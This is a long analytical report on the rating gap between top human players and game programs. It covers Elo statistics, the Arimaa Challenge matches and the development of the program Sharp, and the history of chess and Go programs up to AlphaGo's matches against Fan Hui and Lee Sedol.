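# The gap between top human players and game programs, and what bets on its closing reveal about belief

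## What the gap is and how it is measured

People have used board games to test machines against humans since the 1950s, when programmers wrote the first complete chess programs. Programs now play chess and Go better than anyone alive, though the strongest humans stayed ahead for decades. One question is whether the gap between the best human players and the best programs is shrinking or widening, particularly as games get more complex. Another is what people reveal about their beliefs when they bet on the date a program will win, or offer a prize for a win.

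The gap in strength between top human players and programs has to be measured before we can interpret bets on its closing. A bet needs a rule for settling it, usually a match of a few games on a particular kind of computer, and the result of such a match may not show which side is stronger.

In this report, a program, or bot, is software that plays a game without human help during play. Top humans are the few strongest living players of a game at the time in question. The gap is the strength of top humans minus the strength of the best program, measured in rating points. It is positive while humans are ahead and reaches zero at the crossing. After that it is negative, and its size is the program's lead.

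### How a program plays

The classic game program combines search with evaluation. It tries its legal moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on, as deep as time allows. An evaluation function gives a numerical score to the position at the end of each line. The program then works backwards from these scores, on the assumption that each side will pick its best move.

Alpha-beta search saves time by skipping lines that cannot change the choice. Suppose the program has found a move that secures a value of +0.3, and the first reply it examines to another move gives a value of −1. The second move is worse whatever the remaining replies lead to, so the program drops it. The saving is largest when the program searches good moves early, so programmers put much of their effort into guessing which moves are good before the search.

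*Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* describes a program of this kind, Wu's Sharp. The engineer Omar Syed invented the board game Arimaa in 2002 to be hard for computers, and Sharp won the game's yearly contest between humans and machines in 2015. Sharp's evaluation function adds up terms for material, piece placement, control of the squares where pieces get captured, and much else, in thousands of lines of hand-written code with hundreds of adjustable numbers. Chess programmers have since moved away from writing evaluations by hand. According to release notes on Lichess, a free chess site, version 16.1 of the leading program Stockfish dropped its handcrafted evaluation altogether and judges positions by neural network.

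Self-play means games a program plays against copies or older versions of itself. In training, a neural network can learn from these games which positions tend to win. In testing, programmers use them to check whether a change helped. Wu tested almost every change to Sharp in at least several hundred games against older versions, more than any human champion would agree to play. Some games were run at four seconds a move to collect results quickly, and others at fifteen seconds to confirm them. Wu would have preferred a variety of other opponents, but no other available program was strong enough, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

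### The rating scale

The usual unit of strength is the Elo rating, a number that players gain by winning and lose by losing. Only differences between ratings carry information. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 50%. An advantage of 200 points gives 76%, or odds of about 3:1, and 400 points give 91%, or 10:1. The odds multiply as the points add up: if A stands 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, then A should beat C at about 3.16 × 3.16, which is 10:1. Turned round, the formula converts a score into points:

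D = 400 × log10(score / (1 − score))

The scale assumes that strength is a single quantity, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by a predictable margin. This is often nearly true, but it can fail when a player has a weakness that only certain opponents know how to exploit, and humans and programs have different weaknesses. Wu reports that people could sometimes "swindle" Arimaa programs out of winning positions by giving up pieces to start a direct attack on the goal, because the programs counted the captured pieces as gains even though they no longer mattered.

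### Two speeds

If top humans gain h rating points a year and the best program gains p, the gap changes by h − p a year. A program can therefore improve every year and still fall further behind. This is most likely in a new game, where people are still learning how to play well. In an invented example, the top players of a new game climb from 2300 to 2450 while the best program climbs from 1900 to 1980. The gap grows from 400 to 470 points, and the program's expected score against those players drops from about 9% to 6%.

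The speeds are also not independent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that the highest human rating on record, 2882, is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, since top players learn from them.

Chess currently has the opposite pattern, with humans roughly level or slipping and programs still gaining. *Martinez Surges In December 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), from Chess.com, shows Magnus Carlsen first on the World Chess Federation (FIDE) list at 2840. A year later, ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) still had him first, but at 2804, his lowest rating since 2010. Carlsen lost 36 points, while the average of the three highest-rated players fell by only about 19, from 2815 to 2796. More than half of his loss came from one event in Budapest. At FIDE's rate of adjustment for leading players (ten rating points for each game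 point above or below expectation), that amounts to scoring roughly two points fewer than his rating predicted. A change of this size in one year is little evidence of a trend.

Stockfish's developers announced a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18. They measured this gain in games between programs, so we can't add it to the 36 points and conclude that the lead grew by 80.

### What a short match can show

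Top humans play few games against programs, so evidence about the gap often comes from a handful of results. The program Sharp won the 2015 contest by 7 games to 2, which converts to a gap of 400 × log10(3.5), or about 218 points, in the program's favour.

The Wilson interval, a common way to put bounds on a proportion from few trials, can be used to estimate how far luck could have moved that figure. It contains the underlying win rates that the observed score does not rule out at a chosen level of confidence. For 7 wins in 9 games, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 94%, or from −33 to +468 rating points. The program could therefore have been slightly weaker than its opponents, or strong enough to beat them fourteen times out of fifteen. If two players were exactly equal, a given one would score 7–2 or better about 9% of the time.

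More games narrow the range, but slowly, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of their number. The same proportion of wins gives these intervals:

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7–2 | +218 | −33 to +468 |
| 70–20 | +218 | +132 to +303 |
| 700–200 | +218 | +190 to +245 |

The calculation treats the games as independent trials with a constant chance of winning. But Sharp played three people, who may have differed in strength and could learn from one game to the next, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The uncertainty is smaller in games where draws are common, because a draw moves the score by less than a win or a loss.

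Programs that play only other programs avoid most of this trouble, but forty games are still too few. A tester on the TalkChess forum ran into the problem in *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series* with two builds of the same version of a program called Caissa. The builds should play equally well, but their opponent scored 34% against one and 46% against the other in samples of forty games. Taken at face value, those scores put the two builds almost 90 rating points apart.

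The same noise affects anyone who bets on a match. A program that is truly 100 points weaker than its opponents has an expected score of 36% in each game, but it will win a nine-game match without draws about 19% of the time. Someone who thinks humans are ahead by 100 points should therefore not bet as if a human win were nearly certain.

### Ratings from separate pools

Most humans earn their ratings against humans, and most programs earn theirs against programs. This is a worse problem than noise because more games of the same kind wouldn't fix it. Adding 500 points to every rating in a pool of players changes none of the predictions within that pool, so the level of each pool is a convention. Subtracting a rating in one pool from a rating in the other therefore gives the gap plus an unknown constant.

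*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives an example of how large that constant may be. CCRL is a volunteer group that tests chess programs. It rated Stockfish 18 at 4093 ± 9 in Fischer Random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and at 3829 ± 5 in a related variant, Chess324. Subtracting these ratings from Carlsen's 2804 gives gaps of −1289 and −1025, which imply that the human would score one point in about 1,700 games or one in about 370. Neither Stockfish rating is based on games against people or on ordinary chess.

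*SSDF Ratings are 100% accurate* (Silver, 2004) quotes the computer-chess researcher Guy Haworth, who compared the confusion to mixing up a scale with a weight. Both pools use Elo's scale, but that does not make their ratings comparable.

Keepers of program rating lists have tried to align them with human ratings by hand. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) ranks chess programs by playing them against one another. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF*, the association lowered its whole list six times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in all, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top programs were rated too high compared with humans. Such shifts can change the year in which programs appear to have overtaken humans. AI Impacts puts the year in which the top chess program's rating passed the top human's at 2006, when the SSDF list had Rybka at 2902 and Garry Kasparov's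 rating was 2851. Rybka's 51-point lead was about half the size of the 2000 correction.

Even with the constant settled, a point in one pool may not equal a point in the other. Wu reports both Sharp's gain over its own previous version in fast self-play and its rating on the Arimaa website, where people play as well. Between the 2012 and 2014 versions, the self-play gain was about 200 points, while the site rating at two minutes a move rose by 55. Between 2014 and 2015, the figures were about 400 and 315. Part of the mismatch may be noise, and the speeds of play differed. But a new version may also be good at exploiting the old one's habits, which gains it points in self-play that it won't gain against people. Self-play could also understate an improvement against people. When Wu made Sharp harder to swindle, the change gained about 15 points in self-play, and one would guess that it helped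 more against the humans who did the swindling.

The sound remedy is for people and programs to play each other regularly in a shared pool, such as a website. This puts everyone on one scale, provided that enough of the games are mixed and that strong players take part. If top humans will not play enough, a stand-in may help a little. Kaufman's *Humanized Engine Rating List* estimates how chess programs would rate against people in fast games, using 200-game matches against Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program slowed to about ten positions a second. Kaufman considers it a good proxy for a top human because both occasionally blunder in fast games. The resulting ratings are much closer together than the usual lists would suggest, but their accuracy depends on how well the slowed program represents a top human.

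Handicaps help measure the gap when a match is too lopsided to be informative. Nine wins out of nine are consistent with any lead above about 150 points. If the stronger side instead gives up a piece, or most of its thinking time, until the score is about even, the size of the handicap measures the difference. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on a four-core computer, could hold its own against the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds against two hours. Converting this handicap into points requires knowing how far the program's rating falls each time its thinking time is halved. A factor of 1,000 is about ten halvings, so if each lowered the rating by 60 points (a figure chosen only for illustration), the lead would be about 600 points. In reality the drop varies with the speed of play and the opponent, and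 the developers' claim was an estimate rather than the result of a match.

### Which human, which computer

Human players vary widely in strength. AI Impacts puts a beginner at chess at a rating of around 800, an average player at 1500 and the record at 2882. A program with a true rating of 2100 on that scale would score about 97% against the average player and about 1% against Carlsen at his peak. A report that a program "beats humans" could mean average players or top ones. The gap to the average player closes much earlier. From here on, "the gap" means the gap to top humans unless stated otherwise. The world champion is not always the strongest player, since Carlsen leads the rating list as a former champion.

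A program's rating likewise depends on its computer and time limit, so the Swedish association names the hardware. For *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*, its newest test machine had an eight-core desktop processor, and programs had two hours for their first forty moves. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05*, Leela Chess Zero took first place with a rating of 3591, using a consumer graphics card. Kaufman used a slightly earlier version of the same program, restricted to an ordinary processor and running a large network, as a substitute for a human player.

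The best program on any hardware may beat the top human players years before the best program on a home computer does, so a bet on "a computer" beating the champion could be won earlier than a bet on a desktop program doing so. IBM built a special machine, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov in 1997, whereas the Arimaa contest, as Wu describes it, allowed only common desktop hardware.

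## Arimaa from 2004 to 2015: humans pull ahead, then lose in one year

Few games have a yearly match between strong humans and a leading program. Arimaa had one from 2004 to 2015, so we can look for a trend in the gap. Humans won the first eleven matches, most of them easily, and lost the twelfth by 7 games to 2.

Two players face each other on an eight-by-eight board. Each has, from strongest to weakest, an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits, and may arrange them in any way on the two nearest rows. On each turn, a player takes up to four steps, with one piece or several. Each step moves a piece forwards, backwards or sideways to an empty neighbouring square, but rabbits can't step backwards. A piece can use two steps to push or pull a weaker enemy piece next to it. A piece next to a stronger enemy piece can't move unless it also has a friendly piece next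 to it. Four squares are traps, and a piece on a trap leaves the board if it has no friendly piece next to it. A player normally wins by getting a rabbit to the far row. Because players can combine the four steps in so many ways, an average turn offers about 17,000 different moves.

### Twelve matches

Omar Syed and Aamir Syed, who introduced the game together, offered $10,000 to whoever developed a program that beat a chosen human in an official match before 2020. Under the rules in *2004 Arimaa Challenge*, the match had eight games, and the program ran on a standard computer costing no more than about $1,000, because the Syeds wanted the prize to be won by better software, not better hardware. From 2006 the match had nine games, three against each of three human defenders. A program had to win at least two of the three games against every defender to take the prize, according to Slashdot's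 *Computer Beats Humans At Arimaa* (2015).

The contest's official page, *The Arimaa Challenge*, gives the scores below. The last column converts each score into an Elo rating gap, except for clean sweeps, which have no finite equivalent.

| Year | Humans–program | Gap implied by the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8–0 | no finite value |
| 2005 | 7–1 | +338 |
| 2006 | 8–1 | +361 |
| 2007 | 8–1 | +361 |
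| 2008 | 9–0 | no finite value |
| 2009 | 7–2 | +218 |
| 2010 | 6–3 | +120 |
| 2011 | 8–1 | +361 |
| 2012 | 6–3 | +120 |
| 2013 | 8–1 | +361 |
| 2014 | 7–2 | +218 |
| 2015 | 2–7 | −218 |

Results from single years are too noisy to compare, so it helps to pool them. Programs won 3 of the 43 games played from 2004 to 2008, which corresponds to a gap of about 450 points. From 2009 to 2014 they won 12 of 54, a gap of about 218 points. In 2015, the program Sharp won 7 of 9 games.

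### A champion program that stood still

In 2005 the human defender, Frank Heinemann, beat David Fotland's program Bomb by much more than their ratings predicted. Bomb had lost 8–0 to Omar Syed the year before. The International Computer Games Association's *Arimaa Computer Championship and Challenge 2005* lists Bomb's rating as 1906, and Heinemann's was 55 points higher. Under the Elo formula, that difference gives an expected score of 57.9% per game, or about 4.6 points out of 8. Heinemann scored 7, which would be the expected score for a gap of 338 points.

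Luck could account for this, but a player with a 57.9% chance in each game wins at least seven games out of eight only about 9% of the time. The conditions also favoured the human in a way that ratings would not reflect. The rules allowed the defender to study the earlier games, while nobody could alter the program by hand until the match was over. Heinemann lost the fourth game and won the remaining four. He had two weeks to work out one program whose play would not change, whereas a rating on the site averages over all the opponents a player meets.

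Bomb's play then stayed the same for much longer than two weeks, because Fotland stopped working on the program after 2005. According to Wu, it still kept winning the computer championship through 2008. Top humans were still learning a game only a few years old. They found new ways of attacking, and Fotland was no longer programming defences. Of the two speeds described earlier, p was close to zero for three years, apart from whatever faster computers added, so almost any progress by top humans widened the gap.

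The contest made this easier still. Its rules put the competing programs into the public Arimaa gameroom after each match so that players and programmers could learn from them and return stronger the next year. With Bomb, only the humans could improve, and they could practise against nearly the same program they would face the next year. Some of the widening of the gap was therefore probably specific to Bomb. A new program of equal strength but with different weaknesses might have scored somewhat better.

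The match scores hardly reflect the widening gap, because they were already close to the maximum. Defenders who are 350 points stronger than a program should score about 7.9 out of 9, and defenders who are 500 points stronger about 8.5, so a large increase of 150 points adds only about half a game. Defenders also began giving away pieces and still won, which is better evidence of the gap because an ordinary 8–1 result doesn't show how much strength a player has to spare.

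### Why the scores are a poor measure of the gap

These handicap games count in the official totals, so the totals understate the gap in the years when defenders gave handicaps. Suppose that a piece is worth 200 rating points (an illustrative figure) and that the defender is 350 points stronger than the program. Giving up a piece then lowers the defender's expected score from 88% to 70%, although neither side's strength has changed. A program's win in such a game looks like progress in the table, but the program may have won only because the human had grown confident enough to give a handicap.

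The defenders also changed. Syed (2015) described the prize in retrospect as one for defeating the top human player, but the matches used selected defenders. In 2004 the rules left the choice to the Syeds, and Omar Syed played the match himself. Later matches split nine games among three people. When a defender was weaker than the year's best player, the score understated the gap between the program and top humans. A change from 8–1 to 6–3 could come from a better program or from different defenders.

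It was also not always clear which program was best. In the 2005 selection tournament, Bomb and a program called Clueless both scored 5 out of 6 and split their two games. Bomb went through on a tie-break because its wins were quicker, averaging 32 moves to about 44 for Clueless. Bomb's rating was 247 points higher, so it may well have been the better program.

Later the contest added a screening stage. The top two programs in the computer championship played human volunteers, and the one with the better results went on to face the human defenders. *The 2015 Arimaa World Computer Championship* describes the top two finishers as competing for the right to play the Challenge. In 2011 Sharp won the championship and Marwin finished second, according to *The 2011 Arimaa World Computer Championship*, but Marwin won the screening. In 2014 Sharp finished first again and Ziltoid second, according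 to *The 2014 Arimaa World Computer Championship*, and Ziltoid played the match. The humans' 8–1 win in 2011 and 7–2 win in 2014 were therefore against the championship runner-up.

The contest may still have measured the right program. Sharp was the best at beating other programs, but the gap concerns games against people. If Marwin and Ziltoid really were better against people, the screening worked. But it relied on a limited number of games, which made its results noisy, and at least once it may have held back the stronger program. Because Sharp played no Challenge matches before 2015, the yearly scores until then did not reflect its progress.

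### What an observer could have said at the end of 2014

Most people who wrote about Arimaa before 2015 expected humans to stay ahead for some time. The official page, in text written while the prize was still open, expressed confidence that the game would remain "the domain of humans for years to come", though it also said that better hardware was narrowing the gap. PRWeb's *Humans Regain Victory in Man vs. Machine Match* (2004), a press release about the first match, celebrated the 8–0 win as a return of human dominance over the chessboard. That overstated the result, since the winner had invented the game and the loser was its first strong program. In April 2014 a blog post on the progress of Go programs, *Notch one more for computers*, ended with the consolation that people still had Arimaa.

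Others were less sure. In *Move Ranking and Evaluation in the Game of Arimaa*, an undergraduate thesis finished in March 2011, Wu (2011) distinguished the most recent match from earlier ones, which humans had won soundly. In that 2010 match, the program won three games for the first time. In *Arimaa* (2012), a discussion on a forum for Go players, one participant found it a little surprising that humans were doing so well in a young game with so few players. This is reasonable, since a small community has probably not found its best players yet, but a game with few players also attracts few programmers.

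The scores supported the claim that the gap was smaller than in Bomb's time. Programs had won 7% of their games through 2008 and 22% afterwards. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a rise at least that large only about 3.5% of the time. The split at 2008 isn't arbitrary, because Bomb won its last title that year. The handicap games and the changing defenders weaken this evidence somewhat.

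The results from 2009 to 2014 did not support the claim that the gap was still closing. Humans won 21 games and lost 6 from 2009 to 2011, and had the same record from 2012 to 2014. Yearly scores varied between 8–1 and 6–3, which is slightly less than luck alone would usually produce if the gap never moved, though the swings may have looked like real changes at the time.

Programs were nevertheless improving in those years. Wu lists the ratings of successive versions of Sharp on the Arimaa site at two minutes a move, all taken from the site on the same day in July 2015:

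| Version | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1513 | 2035 | 1980 | 2117 | 2172 | 2487 |

Sharp gained 137 points between its 2010 and 2014 versions, or about 34 a year. If other leading programs improved at roughly that rate, top humans must have improved at a similar rate to keep the scores level, which would fit a young game. Alternatively, the gap may have shrunk by something like 100 points, but 54 games against changing defenders were too few to show it. The 95% interval for the gap in those six years runs from about +108 to +327, so a change of that size could easily go unnoticed.

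An observer who wanted odds on the 2015 match also had to take account of the format. If a program wins each game with probability p, it wins at least two games out of three against one defender with probability p²(3 − 2p), and it has to do so against all three:

chance of the prize = [p²(3 − 2p)]³

With a gap of 218 points, p is 22% and the chance of winning the prize is 0.2%. At the favourable end of the interval, with a gap of 108 points, the chance is still about 2%. Even a program as strong as the defenders would have had one chance in eight, and it would have needed a lead of about 154 points for an even chance. A program was therefore likely to win the prize some time after programs had overtaken the defenders, unless one jumped from well behind to well ahead in one go. Under the original rules of 2004, which required only a majority of eight games against one person and broke ties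 on speed, an equal program would have had an even chance.

Those percentages leave out the possibility of a sudden jump. Sharp had gained 522 points between its 2008 and 2010 versions, but it was then a newcomer catching up with methods that other programmers had already worked out, so an observer could reasonably have doubted that the same thing would happen at the top. Laplace's rule of succession is one crude way to allow for surprises. It puts the chance of a first success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). After eleven lost matches, this gives 1/13, or about 8%, for a win in 2015, and about 29% for at least one win in the five matches from 2015 to 2019. These figures use only the number of losses, but they are probably closer to a sensible belief than 0.2%.

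At the end of 2014, humans were ahead by perhaps 100 to 300 points, a smaller lead than in 2008, and nothing in the scores showed when programs would overtake them. Wu adds, with hindsight, that steady improvement after 2009 had made it a good bet that traditional search would eventually be enough. There was little evidence that programs would need decades, but nobody could have confidently predicted a loss in 2015 without knowing about the work Wu was doing on his program at home.

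### How Sharp improved

The contest required the developer of a winning program to publish a paper about it, so there is a detailed account of what changed. Sharp gained roughly 600 points in self-play over two years, about 400 of them in the year before the match. Its site ratings show the same pattern.

Much of it came from better guesses about which moves to ignore. Nearly all of the 17,000 moves in a typical position are pointless, and a program that examines them evenly can't look far ahead. By 2011 Wu had trained a statistical model to predict what experts would play, using several thousand games by players with ratings of 2100 or more. The model describes each move by its features, such as capturing a horse or arriving on a particular square. Every feature has a strength, which the training adjusts, and the strength of a move is the product of the strengths of its features. Then

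chance that an expert plays the move = strength of the move / total strength of all legal moves

Wu tested the model on 21,000 positions from outside the training set. The expert's move was in the top 1% of the model's list 81% of the time, and in the top 20% more than 99% of the time. Sharp could therefore concentrate on a small part of the list and rarely miss the move an expert would play. But ranking the moves in one position took about a tenth of a second, which was fast enough for the position on the board but too slow for all the later positions in Sharp's search.

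For 2015 Wu found a faster substitute. Sharp now constructs promising moves directly, such as those that defend a weak trap, drag an enemy piece towards a trap or rescue a threatened piece, instead of listing every move and then ranking them. Wu developed these move generators by studying positions from expert games where Sharp rated the expert's move much higher than any the generators had produced. He then wrote a new generator for the most common kind of omission and repeated the process. The finished generators produce about 3% of the legal moves, and choosing only from these loses on average just 6% of a rabbit's value per move. Sharp still examines the other moves, but less deeply, and returns to any that turn out to be good. Chess programs had long used this technique, called late move reduction, but Wu knew of no one who had made it work in Arimaa. The generators immediately gained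 Sharp 80 points in self-play, more than any other single change to the search in several years.

A change from 2014 had prepared the way. Sharp used to search a turn one step at a time. If a four-step elephant move failed, it had to search every other move with the same first step before trying anything else. Wu let it mix complete moves and single steps in one list, so it could go straight from one promising move to the next. This made nine-step searches about 20% faster and sped up deeper ones more. It also let Sharp cut short its search of poor moves without doing the same to good moves that began with the same step.

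The evaluation function improved about as much. The largest gain, nearly 80 points, came from a term for piece alignment, the principle that a piece should stand near the strongest enemy pieces it can beat, so a camel belongs near enemy horses and a horse near enemy dogs. Human players had known this for a long time, but earlier versions of Sharp accounted for it only incompletely. A penalty for crowding strong pieces into one part of the board added about 35 points, although Wu says its results still differed from experts' judgment in some positions.

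The gains Wu gives for single changes, including 15 points for making Sharp harder to swindle, add up to about 210 of the more than 600 points Sharp gained over the two years. The sum is rough, because one improvement can make another more or less valuable. The rest came from the new search structure, faster code and many small refinements, and there was no single discovery that an outsider could have watched for.

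Much of Sharp's knowledge came from top human players. Wu used expert games to train the ranking model and to find what the move generators missed, and he coded players' understanding of strategy into the evaluation by hand. As humans pulled ahead in the years after 2005, they also produced games and theory that a programmer could later use. The delay in using them probably made the eventual catching up more abrupt, though one case can't establish that.

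### The match of 2015

Signs of a change appeared a few weeks before the match. Sharp won 18 games in a row in the computer championship and a preliminary fast tournament, then won 28 games and lost 2 in the screening against humans. If the volunteers had been as strong as the defenders, that score would have implied that Sharp was about 458 rating points stronger than them. The volunteers were presumably weaker, so the result didn't make a Sharp victory certain, but an observer who in December had given Sharp an 8% chance of winning should have given it a good deal more by then.

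Sharp won the prize by winning all six games in the first two rounds. The defenders won two of the three games in the last round. This is only weak evidence that they were learning how to play against Sharp, because the prize was no longer at stake and because two losses placed at random among the nine games would both fall in the last round one time in twelve.

The defenders had had little practice against the 2015 version of Sharp, which was hundreds of points stronger than the version they might have known. From 2006 to 2008, by contrast, defenders had years to get used to Bomb. The contest computer had also been upgraded. Wu estimated Sharp's gains from self-play games in which both versions used a single processor thread, so the estimates leave out any benefit from the better machine. The defenders' lack of practice and the upgrade both helped Sharp in the match, but neither would show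 up as a difference in skill between its 2014 and 2015 versions.

Wu was cautious about the result. In an *Alumni profile* from Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where he had studied, he said that he had been confident but had not expected so decisive a win, and he credited one lucky experiment that year. In the paper, he writes that the match probably took some luck too, that Sharp was at least close to the level of the top players, and that a program that clearly dominated them would take further work. He also thought time limits mattered. In July 2015 Sharp, with some human assistance, began an exhibition game at one week per move against a team that included many top players, and Wu considered the team the likely favourite.

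This caution is justified because, although the score implies a lead of 218 points, the interval given earlier includes a small human advantage. Sharp had probably passed the defenders at the contest's playing speed, but by an unknown margin. A program still 218 points behind would score 7 or more out of 9 in only about one match in 1,600, so Sharp had very probably closed most of a gap of about 200 points within a year.

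One blog post, *Arimaa Part 1* (2015), reported that Syed had annulled the result because of a side bet on the match. The official page contradicts this, listing the Challenge as won on April 18, 2015 and no longer open.

The yearly matches ended there. In *Game Over, Arimaa?*, Lewis (2015) asked whether the game still had a reason to exist, and reported that Syed had announced in May that he would step down as leader of the Arimaa community. By 2020 there were reports of neural-network programs stronger than Sharp, and a new match between humans and a program had been announced for 2021. The official list of results still ends with Sharp's 7–2 win, so there is no comparable later score for measuring how large the programs' lead has become.

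## How fast the gap closed in chess and Go

The gap closes at a speed of p − h, where p is the best program's yearly gain in rating points and h is the yearly gain of top humans. In Arimaa the gap probably widened for several years, and in the final year it may have closed by more than 200 points. Chess and Go have much longer records, starting with programs that played like beginners.

### Chess

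AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, starts its record of chess program ratings in 1957 with the Bernstein program, rated about 800. By 2006, when it dates programs overtaking the best human players, Rybka had reached 2902. Ratings therefore rose 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 a year. The starting figure comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it, but an error of 200 points would change the average by only about 4 points a year.

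By comparison, the record human rating rose only 31 points, from Kasparov's 2851 to Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. But human ratings would not show an improvement shared by all players, and the later part of the chess series comes from games between programs, so the gap may actually have closed somewhat more slowly.

Progress was also steady. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best program on the Swedish association's list gained about 50 points a year, fairly smoothly, from 1985 to 2007. An older estimate by L. Stephen Coles gives about 40 a year from 1960. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps between 1984 and 2018 and measured each one in years of ordinary progress. None equaled ten years, and the most notable, in 2008, equaled about four, or roughly 200 points. The association had changed its test computers just as a new version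 of Rybka took the lead. Grace reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points from the change, so more than half of the jump may have come from the new machines.

### Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale that goes up to 9. A difference of one amateur grade equals about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player puts on the board before the game.

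In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts reports that the first Go program appeared in 1968, that programs were better than beginners by 1987 at the latest, and that they passed the best humans in 2017. Crossing the human range therefore took more than 30 years. She chose 2017 because AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie that May, and a new version then won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. If the May version had more than an 11% chance of beating Ke Jie in each game, the new one should have had more than an even chance. A score of 89–11 corresponds to a gain of 363 Elo points. Sharp's gains in self-play shrank when it faced people, so this gain needs some discount too, but the argument doesn't depend on all 363 points because the May version had already won its match.

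Before AlphaGo, Go programs gained about one stone a year for three decades, according to Grace. The early evidence is rough and comes mostly from handicap games against people. Until 2000, the Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament, offered prizes for beating trainee professionals at smaller and smaller handicaps. The winning handicap fell by a little under one stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change for another three. At the end of 1997, the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against Taiwanese trainees with an 11-stone handicap. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts the trainees as amateur 6 dan, which would put Handtalk at around 6 kyu.

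An experienced opponent would have put it much lower. According to the same site's list of human–computer games, someone who keeps playing one program can improve against it by nine stones or more, and in 1998 very strong players could beat programs even after giving them 25 stones. The gap around that time was therefore between 11 stones and more than twice that, depending on how well the human knew the program.

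The methods that worked in chess worked poorly in Go. A Go position can have hundreds of legal moves, so a program can't look far ahead, and counting stones is a poor way to judge who is winning. According to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly helped Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no hand-written evaluation. The program plays random moves from a position to the end of the game many times, and values the position by the share of these playouts it wins. It runs more playouts on the moves that have done well so far. Faster computers can run more playouts, so extra processing power was useful again. By 2009 programs held low amateur dan ranks on KGS, a public Go server, and in 2011 a program called Zen reached 5 dan there. In 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with handicaps of five stones and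 then four. A rival program, Crazy Stone, beat another 9-dan professional, Yoshio Ishida, with a four-stone handicap in 2013.

By 2014 this progress seemed to have stalled. Crazy Stone lost a match on even terms to an amateur 6 dan, though it won one game. ChessBase's *alphago vs lee sedol history in the making* says that the Monte Carlo method had "no obvious way forward" and that doubling the processors no longer gained much. Under the conventions of computer-go.info, a four-stone handicap is worth about three and a half stones, so an observer who assumed programs would gain a stone a year would have expected them to catch up with 9-dan professionals in 2016 or 2017. Ishida was 65, so the best active players were probably somewhat further ahead. But someone who extrapolated from only the most recent results, which showed almost no progress, would have expected a much longer wait.

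### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Programmers began trying deep neural networks in Go in late 2014. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo used them. Its policy network picked out promising moves, and its value network estimated who was winning. The networks learned from human expert games and then from self-play. Without any search, they played about as well as the best Monte Carlo programs. AlphaGo combined them with a Monte Carlo search.

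In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in all five formal games of a private match in London. Brundage (2016) notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with less time per move. By the time DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, it had challenged Lee Sedol, who had dominated international Go for a decade. Lee was still about third in the world in 2015, according to 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo*. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

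A 4–1 score implies a lead of 241 points, with a 95% interval from −88 to +570. An equally strong player would do at least as well 19% of the time. The match left some doubt about who was stronger, which is a reason to date the crossing to 2017, though it more likely than not happened in 2016.

AlphaGo improved very quickly between the two matches. It scored 80% against Fan Hui over all ten games, and 80% against Lee five months later. The conventions of computer-go.info put a 2-dan professional like Fan about two and a third stones below a 9-dan like Lee, so AlphaGo seems to have gained about that much in five months, compared with the usual one stone a year. This estimate is rough because there were so few games, some of them at faster speeds. AlphaGo used about the same computing power in both matches, so most of the gain presumably came from more training and better software.

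### Was AlphaGo a break in the trend?

AlphaGo was far ahead of other programs. Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports that a version running on a single machine won all but one of 500 games against them, and beat them even after giving them four free moves. If a free move is worth about a stone, AlphaGo was at least four years ahead at the usual rate of about a stone a year. A four-year lead would be about the size of the 2008 jump in chess and well short of ten years, but the actual lead may have been larger.

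Brundage, writing the day before the Lee match, thought this comparison exaggerated the jump. It left out the newest rivals, which were also starting to use neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas individuals, pairs or university groups had written most earlier Go programs.

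Hardware made a large difference too. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs). With 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, it was rated around 2200, which Brundage judged only slightly higher than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest versions were rated well over 3000. Going from one GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, so AlphaGo gained an average of 100 points or more per doubling.

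Most of that gain came early. The version that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which used eight. That score corresponds to a 210-point advantage, or about 47 points for each doubling of GPUs. Eight GPUs were enough to beat almost every other program almost every time, so AlphaGo's cluster was less important than it might appear.

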